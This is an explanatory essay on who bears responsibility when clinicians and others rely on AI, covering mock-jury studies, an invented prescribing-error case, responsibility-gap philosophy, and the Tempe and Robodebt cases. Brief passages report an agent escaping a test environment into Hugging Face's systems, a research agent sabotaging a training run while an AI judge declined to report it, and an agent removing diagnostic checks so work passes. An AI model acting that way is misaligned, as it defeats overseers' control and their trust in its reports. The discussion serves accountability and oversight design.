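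A machine's better average does not show that a particular override was careless. Suppose the machine is right about 95 patients in 100, and the doctor, working alone, is right about 90. She may still be right to overrule it for the few patients about whom she has information it lacks, such as an old scan from another hospital. A court should compare her decision with what competent colleagues would have done with the same information about the patient.

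Gerke's team held focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons. The surgeons did not see AI as part of current standard care, though many thought it would be in future. They generally accepted that the final responsibility was theirs, according to Medical Economics (2025).

### The radiologist who disagreed with the AI

Price and colleagues' analysis is less helpful when a doctor misses something on a scan, because she has not chosen between a standard treatment and an unusual one. Jurors instead have to decide whether a competent colleague would have seen the abnormality. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues tested whether an AI's result affects that decision.

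*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) describes a study in which researchers recruited 1,334 American adults. Each participant read about a lawsuit by a patient or family against a radiologist and answered yes or no to whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. In one case, read by 652 participants, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, read by 682, the radiologist had missed lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly divided the participants in each case into five groups. The results come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

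| What participants learned | Sided with the plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of the scans it flags are normal | 48.8% | 73.1% |

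A radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI was judged more harshly than one who had no AI, by 17 percentage points in one case and 13.5 in the other. Agreeing with a wrong AI made no clear difference. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein calls the effect of disagreeing an "AI penalty" and thinks people may assume AI is "magic".

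Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false removed the penalty in the brain-bleed case. In the lung-cancer case, it reduced the share siding with the plaintiff by less than 6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group. The evidence that disclosing error rates helps the defence therefore comes mostly from the brain-bleed case.

There is a good reason to give jurors the AI's error rate anyway. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans, 500 of which are normal. A radiologist correctly dismisses 480 of the normal scans and wrongly dismisses 10 of the abnormal ones. No one sues over the 480, so a jury will hear about only one of the 10. Without the error rate, jurors may not realise how often she was right to disagree with the AI.

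It is less obvious why participants were more lenient when they learned that the AI wrongly clears 1% of scans. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that people who know a machine is imperfect are less likely to blame a radiologist for missing something. But participants may also have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if such a reliable AI missed it. An experiment with a much less reliable AI could separate the two explanations. Participants should be at least as lenient if the first is right and less lenient if the second is.

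### Looking twice

The same group published a second experiment in *Nature Health* in March 2026, with 282 participants. In its scenario, a radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the other he read it both before and after.

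Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that nearly 75% of participants decided that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in his duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice. The mistake and injury were the same in both versions, so participants must have given him credit for how he reached his conclusion. The 53% is close to the 56.3% who sided with the plaintiff in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved, so a second reading may remove most of the penalty, although the samples were different.

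Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading every scan twice takes longer, and leaves each practice to weigh the time against the legal risk. This experiment could not show whether radiologists who read twice miss fewer bleeds, which is the more important question. They might, because the first reading gives them an opinion that does not depend on the machine. But a radiologist who only glanced at the scan twice could also gain the legal protection, even if he caught no more bleeds.

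### Accepting or rejecting unusual treatment

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, studied how ordinary American adults judge treatment decisions by presenting them with the chemotherapy example in March 2020. The software recommended either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or 4,500 mg, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm in every version. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the 2,060 people who finished, mostly for failing comprehension questions, but including them did not change the conclusions.

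Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| The doctor's decision | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German doctors | German public |
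|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Accepted advice to give the high dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected the high dose and gave the standard one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Rejected the standard dose and gave the high one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

All four groups gave the lowest rating to the doctor who overrode the machine to depart from standard care, which fits the legal analysis. The middle rows do not match Price and colleagues' analysis that a doctor who rejects the high dose should be safe from liability and one who accepts it should be liable if it injures the patient. The Americans in 2020 rated accepting the high dose as slightly more reasonable than rejecting it, and the later groups saw no clear difference. Tobia and colleagues concluded that people give weight to both standard care and the machine's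 advice.

The effect of rejecting standard advice seems to have weakened. For Americans, the gap between the first and last rows fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. The overall pattern persisted, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the smaller gap suggests that jurors may now be more tolerant of a doctor who disagrees with a machine. Differences between the two samples might also explain part of the change.

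The German doctors were the most lenient, and gave almost equal ratings to the two doctors who accepted the machine's advice. A court's expert might therefore be sympathetic to a German doctor who followed a machine. But the German raters all came from one of four university hospitals, and may not judge cases as experienced court experts would.

### Defensive tests, deference and avoidance

In a 2025 opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University and two co-authors argued that AI meant to help doctors could impose "an immense, almost superhuman, burden" on them, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). Doctors have to know when to rely on the AI and when to override it. Myers and his co-authors observed that people consistently consider doctors more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system or regulators, according to Bettelheim's *Doctors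 who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026). The three thought this was because doctors appear to control how the AI is used.

Doctors can protect themselves from lawsuits by ordering another test whenever the machine flags something. Suppose a radiologist feels sure that 1,000 flags are false but is wrong about 5 of them. If she orders a follow-up scan for all 1,000 patients, 995 have a scan they did not need. This may be worthwhile for possible brain bleeds, but for small spots on the lung it could mean extra radiation and weeks of worry for very little benefit. She bears almost none of that harm but would suffer badly from a lawsuit, so she has a reason to order the scan even when her patient would be better off without it.

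A doctor could also adopt the machine's answer. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State Health News that doctors have an incentive not to disagree with AI because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". This incentive adds to automation bias, and patients suffer when doctors accept a wrong answer from the machine.

A third way to reduce the risk is to avoid the machine. Johns Hopkins Medicine (2023) describes a mathematical model by Dai and colleagues, which predicts that doctors will overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them. Consulting it about an uncertain case is riskier, because they may then have to justify rejecting its advice. Doctors would therefore use AI less in uncertain cases, where a second opinion could help most. This is only a prediction, but psychiatrists and other doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential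 Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI, for example about whether a patient might attempt suicide.

Hospitals may react in the same way. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, warn that exaggerated fears of liability can make organisations too cautious about adopting AI. The AMA's proposed liability shield would relieve some of the pressure on doctors but not on hospitals.

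### From mock juries to real verdicts

The experiments are better evidence of what sways jurors than of how often doctors will lose. Doctors win most American malpractice cases that reach a jury, yet in both of the 2025 experimental cases more than half of the participants sided with the plaintiff even when no AI was involved. Participants read a short description on their own, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, who may disagree about the AI, and then have to persuade one another.

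Jury deliberation could make the AI penalty larger. If a court drew 12 jurors at random from people like the participants in the brain-bleed case, a majority would initially favour the plaintiff about 56% of the time with no AI, and about 92% of the time if the AI had found the bleed. If juries usually settle on the view of their initial majority, a 17-point difference in individual opinion could become a 36-point difference in verdicts.

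Most malpractice claims settle before a verdict, but lawyers negotiate based on the verdict they expect. An AI's flag could therefore raise a settlement even if no jury hears about it.

Real cases offer little guidance so far. Experts told Bettelheim that there are few precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in a field like radiology, and Tacconelli and colleagues used invented cases partly because there were too few real ones. The Alabama ruling on heart-screening software was about the developer's liability. The Kentucky lawsuit over a false face match involved a professional who followed a machine, but the court ruled on police powers under the Constitution. That ruling can only suggest how a court might treat a doctor who followed a machine without checking anything else.

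### What to record

If jurors give a radiologist credit for reading a scan twice, he needs to be able to prove that he did. The software can automatically save its version number, its output as the radiologist saw it, and the times he opened the scan and the output. *Radiologist burnout* mentions that some institutions already keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. Where the work allows it, the radiologist should also record his own opinion before he sees the machine's.

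A doctor who overrides the machine should write down what he checked and why he disagreed. For example, he might write, "AI flagged possible bleed, left frontal. Read before and after flag. Unchanged since 2024 scan, looks like calcification. Repeat scan if headache worsens." The note takes less than a minute to write, and another doctor can check it against the 2024 scan.

A doctor who follows the machine should record at least one relevant fact that he checked himself, such as the patient's allergies or latest kidney test, because writing only "Agree with AI" doesn't explain his decision. Writing a note for every routine agreement would use up much of the time the machine saves, so a hospital could require written reasons only for overrides and for advice that departs from standard care. If the doctor follows unusual advice and it injures the patient, he is likely to be liable under Price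 and colleagues' analysis, so he particularly needs to show why he thought it was right for that patient.

The hospital should keep the error rates it has measured for each version of the software. A doctor cannot easily reconstruct them years later, and if the judge admits them as evidence, they may help jurors understand why he dismissed a flag from the software.

A loan officer who overrides a credit score, or a security analyst who reconnects a computer that the software isolated, can keep similar notes. They should write them when they make the decision and date any later corrections, because a court will have little reason to trust an explanation someone wrote after learning of the harm. Honest notes can also count against a professional if they show that her reason was bad, which is part of being accountable for the decision.

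## After an error: finding who is responsible

A professional's notes from the time of a decision are useful after an error only if nobody loses or changes them. What a clinic or company does in the first few days can therefore determine whether anyone finds out who was responsible.

In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman has taken the blood thinner apixaban for three years because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. Her clinic lets an AI system renew such prescriptions by itself, under the name of a doctor she has never met. When she requests another 90 days' supply, the chatbot asks about new symptoms. She types that her stomach has hurt for two weeks, "probably the ibuprofen for my knee". She has a new ulcer, which is dangerous for anyone on a blood thinner. The AI should have referred her to a doctor, but it renews the prescription. Nine days later she collapses from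 internal bleeding and spends a week in intensive care before recovering.

### The first days

The clinic should immediately stop the AI from renewing blood thinners. Its doctors have to take over the requests, because patients who run out of the drug may have strokes. Other patients may already be in danger, so the clinic should call everyone whose blood thinners the AI recently renewed. If it renewed them for 400 people in the past 90 days, a nurse who spends five minutes on each call can phone them all in about 33 hours. The clinic shouldn't try to repair the system until it understands the fault. Knight Capital's engineers changed their software before they understood what was wrong with it, and spread the fault to seven more servers.

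On the same day, the clinic and the developer should preserve the evidence, because the next update may replace the model. They need the exact version and its settings, the whole conversation, the pharmacy records it consulted, and the documents showing who approved its use. A working copy of the model is especially valuable because investigators can resubmit the woman's request. If the model renews the drug in all of 100 attempts, it has a systematic fault that testing should have found, but if it does so in only 2, even careful testers might have missed the problem.

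Good records can allow investigators to reconstruct what happened in great detail. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben (2026) reports in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days. He recommends logs that nobody can alter, which record the context of each action and who authorised it. He also wants the means of stopping an agent to be outside the agent.

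Someone then has to tell the woman that a machine renewed her prescription, that no doctor saw her request, and that she had reported the warning signs. She needs this information for her treatment, and she is owed an explanation whoever is at fault, although the clinic may worry that it will help her sue. Since 2014, National Health Service hospitals in England have had a legal duty to tell patients about serious harm of this kind and apologise.

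The clinic should also report the case to the regulator, which may know of similar cases elsewhere. If the AI legally counts as a medical device, an American hospital has ten working days to notify the manufacturer of a serious injury, and must also report a death to the FDA.

Investigators have to work out what each party knew, what it could have done and what it was supposed to do. They should judge this as of the day of the renewal, because the danger will look obvious afterwards. The lead investigator should be independent of the clinic and the developer, since each benefits if the other is found at fault.

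### How computing hides who is accountable

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm involving computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer et al., 2022), which she co-wrote, updates them for machine learning.

Nissenbaum called one barrier the problem of many hands. Several teams and companies usually contribute to a program, and it may fail because of the code, the hardware or the way the two interact. Machine learning adds the people who chose the data, defined the task and selected the model. The developer of the clinic's AI may have adapted a general model from a larger company, whose engineers never thought about blood thinners. Those engineers may share the blame if they did not specify what the model was suitable for.

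Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. This excuse is more plausible for learned systems because even good ones make errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. The developer can dismiss any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%. If accuracy later falls well below 94%, the developer can call that a bug too, though the real cause may be careless testing.

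People also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Companies claim ownership of their software but refuse liability for it in their terms of service, as Doctronic did before Utah intervened.

Vague language can make it harder to find who is responsible. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 people who develop, study or use health care AI in the United States. The interviewees disagreed about what makes a system "agentic", and the researchers concluded that this lets developers, deployers and regulators each place responsibility on someone else.

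These barriers make it hard to find who is responsible, but they do not mean that nobody is. Cooper and colleagues consider it a solvable technical problem to trace a harm through reused models. Other philosophers have argued that even a perfect investigation may find nobody to blame.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument has four steps:

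1. It is fair to hold people responsible only if they had enough control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. The operator answers for what it does within that specification, and the manufacturer answers if it behaves differently.
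3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Neither therefore has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

Candles illustrate the second step. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is normally responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. As an example of a learning machine, Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevators had changed their behaviour since leaving the factory.

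Matthias did not think a human check could close the responsibility gap. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check each diagnosis, nobody would need the program. He also thought society could not do without such machines, so it would have to find a new way to deal with the gap.

The third step fits many medical systems less well than the elevators, because developers often keep a model fixed between updates. But even a fixed model's output can be hard to predict in a particular case, so a weaker version of the step still holds.

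The move to the fourth step is more doubtful. The manufacturer can measure how often the elevators strand someone, even though it cannot know which passenger they will strand. Matthias dismissed such figures in a footnote because they do not rule out errors. But people are often responsible for risks they know only roughly. A woman who drives through a town at 100 miles an hour cannot predict whom she will hit, and nobody would excuse her for that reason. Matthias himself allowed in another footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without adequate warnings.

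In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reached a stricter conclusion about weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, for reasons of its own. He started from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he argued, we "treat our enemy like vermin". He then considered who could be held responsible for the bombing.

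The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong target. They also cannot control a machine that learns from experience, any more than parents can control their grown-up children. The commander took a risk by sending the aircraft, like an officer who fires artillery that may miss. But artillery does not choose its targets, and the more freely the aircraft chooses, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choice.

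The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argued that only something that can be punished can be responsible, and that punishment must make its subject suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. He thought no foreseeable machine would meet that condition. He argued that a just war requires somebody to be responsible, so if nobody is, armies should not use autonomous weapons.

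Sparrow compared these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear full responsibility. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of his time were still similar to artillery. He also noted that having a human make the decision does not always remove the problem, because that person may rely on information from a machine, as the Patriot crew did when they shot down the Tornado.

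### Must there be a gap?

Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist, some accept them but are not very worried, and others want to close them. Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* groups the positions in roughly this way.

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) belongs to the first group. Its argument relies on responsibility taking several forms, so the clinic's director may have to justify letting a machine renew blood thinners, or change how the clinic works, even if she does not deserve blame for the woman's bleeding.

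In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks when responsibility gaps are supposed to occur, without ruling them out. He describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify its risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is plainly responsible because she was careless, even though she could not have predicted exactly what it would do. Someone who uses an autonomous machine recklessly or to do harm is also plainly responsible. A gap can therefore arise only if everyone took proper care. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is blameless with an autonomous one.

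He also argues that such gaps would do little harm. Careless people could still be blamed, sued and punished, so people would still have good reasons to take care. As for Sparrow's worry about respect, he thinks an army could honour the dead in other ways, such as with a monument, and that avoiding killing civilians shows more respect, even if this requires autonomous weapons.

The argument about incentives is convincing, but the one about respect is less so, because a monument does not tell a family why their son died. Champagne objects in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that, given what "responsibility" and "gap" mean, people cannot coherently accept that there is a responsibility gap and be indifferent to it. But Königs could call the same situation an absence of blame, and they would still disagree about whether it matters.

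John Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps may even be welcome. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) is about choices in which every option wrongs somebody. Suppose two patients need the last bed in intensive care. The doctor can persuade herself that the choice is not really tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it and live with the consequences. Passing it to a colleague only moves the burden, but passing it to a machine might spare everyone that burden, if people accept that nobody is to blame for the result.

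Anyone who has watched a doctor make such a choice will see the appeal, but somebody still has to decide how the machine ranks patients and be able to defend the ranking. A hospital would also be tempted to describe ordinary mistakes as tragic choices. The woman's renewal was an ordinary mistake, because there was a right answer, which was to send her to a doctor.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "the responsibility gap" is several problems. It may be that nobody is culpable, that nobody can explain a decision to the person it affected, that officials cannot account for it to the public, or that the people who build and use a system do not realise they have a duty to prevent harm. These problems need different remedies. For example, a better log may help a clinic explain a decision, but it will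 not make a careful engineer culpable.

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, a phrase that campaigners had used about autonomous weapons. They wanted to prevent gaps in responsibility. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and appreciate that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

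Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. A prescribing system could meet both if it reliably stopped whenever a patient reported signs of bleeding, and if a medical director understood its weaknesses and knew that she would answer for them. Doctors signed every rejection from Cigna's PxDx, but the system would probably fail the tracking condition because it compared codes and could not respond to anything else in a patient's file.

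The conditions help in designing a system, but they are matters of degree, and it is unclear how much tracking is enough. A company could also abuse the tracing condition by training a junior employee, having him sign a statement that he understands the system, and leaving the important decisions to others. Whoever accepts responsibility therefore needs the power to change the system or switch it off.

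### Why sanctions do not deter a machine

Sanctions are meant to prevent errors as well as punish them. A doctor tempted to skip a check knows she could lose her licence, which may deter her. DeBardeleben calls the lack of such a deterrent for machines "accountability asymmetry". Engineers can retrain the AI or switch it off after the woman's bleeding, but no threat to a career could have deterred it from renewing her prescription.

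His main example is an AI agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the program finish by loosening an error tolerance or removing a diagnostic check, which might hide a real fault in the physics. A scientist who did this deliberately would know it could damage her future. An agent might predict the consequences just as well and still take the shortcut because it has nothing to lose.

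One objection is that penalties on the company are enough, as they are for autopilots and medical devices. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but points out that such penalties can prevent an error only if they lead the company to put controls in place before the machine acts. Another objection is that future systems might care about their own survival or reputation. He thinks deliberately giving them such concerns could be dangerous, because they might resist shutdown or hide their defects.

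He recommends never letting the process that proposes an action be the only one to approve and audit it. A second AI may not be independent of the first. In one set of simulations by Anthropic, a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge that shared the objection declined to report the sabotage.

DeBardeleben perhaps overestimates how much sanctions improve human decisions. Many doctors are careful because they care about their patients, and the threat of losing her licence does not help an exhausted doctor notice an ulcer. His argument is most useful for deciding whom to investigate. Before an agent broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced hacking, weakened its tendency to refuse, and relied on a barrier that failed. Some described the break-in as a model that "went rogue", but people made all three of these choices and, unlike the agent,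 can be asked to explain them.

### Blaming the nearest person

Investigators can also err by settling on a culprit too quickly. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the people who operate automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator, as the nearest person, takes the blame for a failure they had only limited power to prevent, and this protects the technology's reputation.

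One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the wings lost lift, when he should have lowered it. But two of the three pilots had flown mainly in highly automated aircraft, and the controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the nose was far too high and started again when they lowered it, so the correct action seemed wrong. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

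Elish objects to the way the system was judged, without claiming that the pilots made no mistakes. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it hands over to the pilot with the specified time to react, even though people are known to be bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. If the handover then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be found at fault.

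She does not expect this to happen after every accident. In the Therac-25 overdoses, the operators could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. A crumple zone is more likely after a sudden, highly publicised accident in which someone was sitting at the controls.

### Tempe and Robodebt

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had all of those features. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Within days, the public could watch a video of the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looking down just before the impact. The city's police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault.

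Federal investigators later found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software kept reclassifying her, partly because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking and reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety culture and driver supervision, and Arizona's weak oversight.

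Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors said she had been streaming a television show on her phone, though her lawyers disputed that she was watching it.

Vasquez was partly responsible for the crash, since watching the road was her job and she could probably have prevented it by doing so. But Uber's managers had given one person a monotonous task that people are known to do badly, and had disabled the automatic braking that might have compensated for her inattention. The outcome was unfair mainly because she was the only person convicted.

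No single employee controlled Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015 to 2019, the government used software to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. The software divided a person's annual income evenly across the year and compared the result with the income they had reported every two weeks.

This method fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and correctly reports no income for the remaining 13 fortnights. The software spreads his $13,000 over 26 fortnights and assigns $500 to each. It therefore records $6,500 of unreported income that never existed, and he has to prove it wrong. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people in this way.

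A royal commission, a powerful form of Australian public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It called the scheme "crude and cruel" and examined who had proposed it, who had known that it was probably illegal, and who had kept this from the cabinet. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income did not comply with the law. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison denied this. The commission also referred several people for possible civil or criminal proceedings. A separate investigation found in 2024 that 12 current or former public servants had breached their code of conduct.

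The inquiries' powers and tasks, rather than the technology, explain why the Robodebt commission reached much more senior people than the Arizona prosecutors did. Robodebt's software was simple enough for an accountant to check by hand, so there was no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, although many people shared responsibility. The commission could compel witnesses and documents, and it was asked to explain a whole scheme. The prosecutors had to decide whether they could prove a crime, and they had a video of one person failing at her task. Investigators of the next serious failure should therefore have a duty to examine the people who authorised the system. They should also work faster, since the commission reported more than three years after the scheme ended.

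### Who is responsible for the renewal?

Suppose investigators of the blood-thinner case find that the model often misinterpreted patients' casual mentions of symptoms. They reconstruct the position each of the four parties was in on the day of the renewal.

| Party | Knowledge | Control | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named prescriber | Knew that the AI renewed drugs under his name, but never saw this request | Could have withdrawn his name or asked to see blood-thinner requests | To take care over prescriptions he puts his name to |
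| Clinic | A nurse had reported two similar mistakes in January | Could have switched off blood-thinner renewals | To monitor the system and protect its patients |
| Developer | Had confirmed the fault in January and scheduled a correction for April | Could have sent every patient with a new symptom to a doctor in the meantime | To correct known dangers and warn its customers |
| Regulator | Had approved the system on results mostly for other drugs, and nobody had told it about the fault | Could have required separate results for blood thinners | To examine the evidence before approving |

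The developer deserves most of the blame, because it knew about the danger, could easily have prevented it and left patients exposed for months. The clinic also had a warning and ignored it. The regulator did not know about the fault, but it should have asked for evidence on the most dangerous drugs, so it owes the public an explanation.

The prescriber is the most likely to be blamed, since only his name is on the bottle. He could not have prevented this renewal, and it would be wrong to treat him as if he had read the woman's message and ignored it. But he agreed to put his name to decisions he would never see, and he can fairly be criticised for that. People may even blame the patient for taking ibuprofen, although she told the clinic about it.

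There is no responsibility gap in this version. To create one, suppose that nobody had been warned, the developer had tested the model on 30,000 realistic requests, the clinic had checked samples every week, and the regulator had demanded separate results for blood thinners. When investigators repeat the woman's request 100 times, the model renews the drug twice. A doctor who read the same message and renewed the drug would have been negligent, but no person read it and everyone seems to have been careful.

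This case is probably the best answer to Königs's challenge, and it is where Matthias's argument looks strongest, since nobody could have predicted the error. But an investigator should not be too quick to accept that everyone was careful. A few lines of ordinary code could have sent every message containing the word "ibuprofen" to a doctor, whatever the model's output. DeBardeleben recommends this kind of independent check. If competent developers normally include one, leaving it out was careless, and there is no responsibility gap.

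But if the system had such a check and it failed because the woman misspelled the word, perhaps nobody is to blame. If Sparrow's rule about war applied to medicine, the clinic should never have used the AI, even if it harmed fewer patients than doctors did. That seems too strict, because patients also suffer unforeseeable side effects from drugs, and few people would ban every drug that might cause one.

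The clinic would still have to explain why it had accepted a small risk of such errors, correct the fault and help the woman obtain compensation through whatever legal route is open to her. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether someone could also close the gap by declaring themselves responsible. It would probably mean something to the woman if the medical director visited her and took responsibility for what had happened. But this would not make a careful director blameworthy, and it should follow the investigation rather than replace it.

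### Electronic persons

If no human is to blame, one could try to make the machine legally responsible. A committee of the European Parliament suggested creating "electronic persons" in May 2016, and the Parliament's 2017 resolution presented them as a long-term option. These robots would have been required to make good any damage they caused.

Companies have no feelings, yet they are legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and be sued. An electronic person with its own fund could similarly pay the woman without anyone having to prove which engineer or doctor had made a mistake.

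But a robot has only the money somebody gives it. If the woman's losses come to $1,000,000 and the developer has put $200,000 into the AI's fund, she may lose the other $800,000, while the developer keeps the profits. Businesses have used legal persons this way before. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York case from 1966, a man hit by a taxi found that the owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with only two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court rejected his initial claim against the owner personally. A legislature could require a larger fund, but it could just as easily require the developer to carry that much insurance, without creating a new kind of legal person.

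In April 2018 more than 150 European experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter against the proposal. They argued that it overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do and was influenced too much by science fiction. They also feared that it would relieve manufacturers of responsibility. Unlike a company, whose directors can be questioned, fined or imprisoned, an electronic person might have nobody who could be held responsible for it. Taking away its money would not deter it, for the reasons DeBardeleben gives.

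The Commission did not adopt the idea. The Parliament itself stated in its October 2020 proposal on strict liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience.
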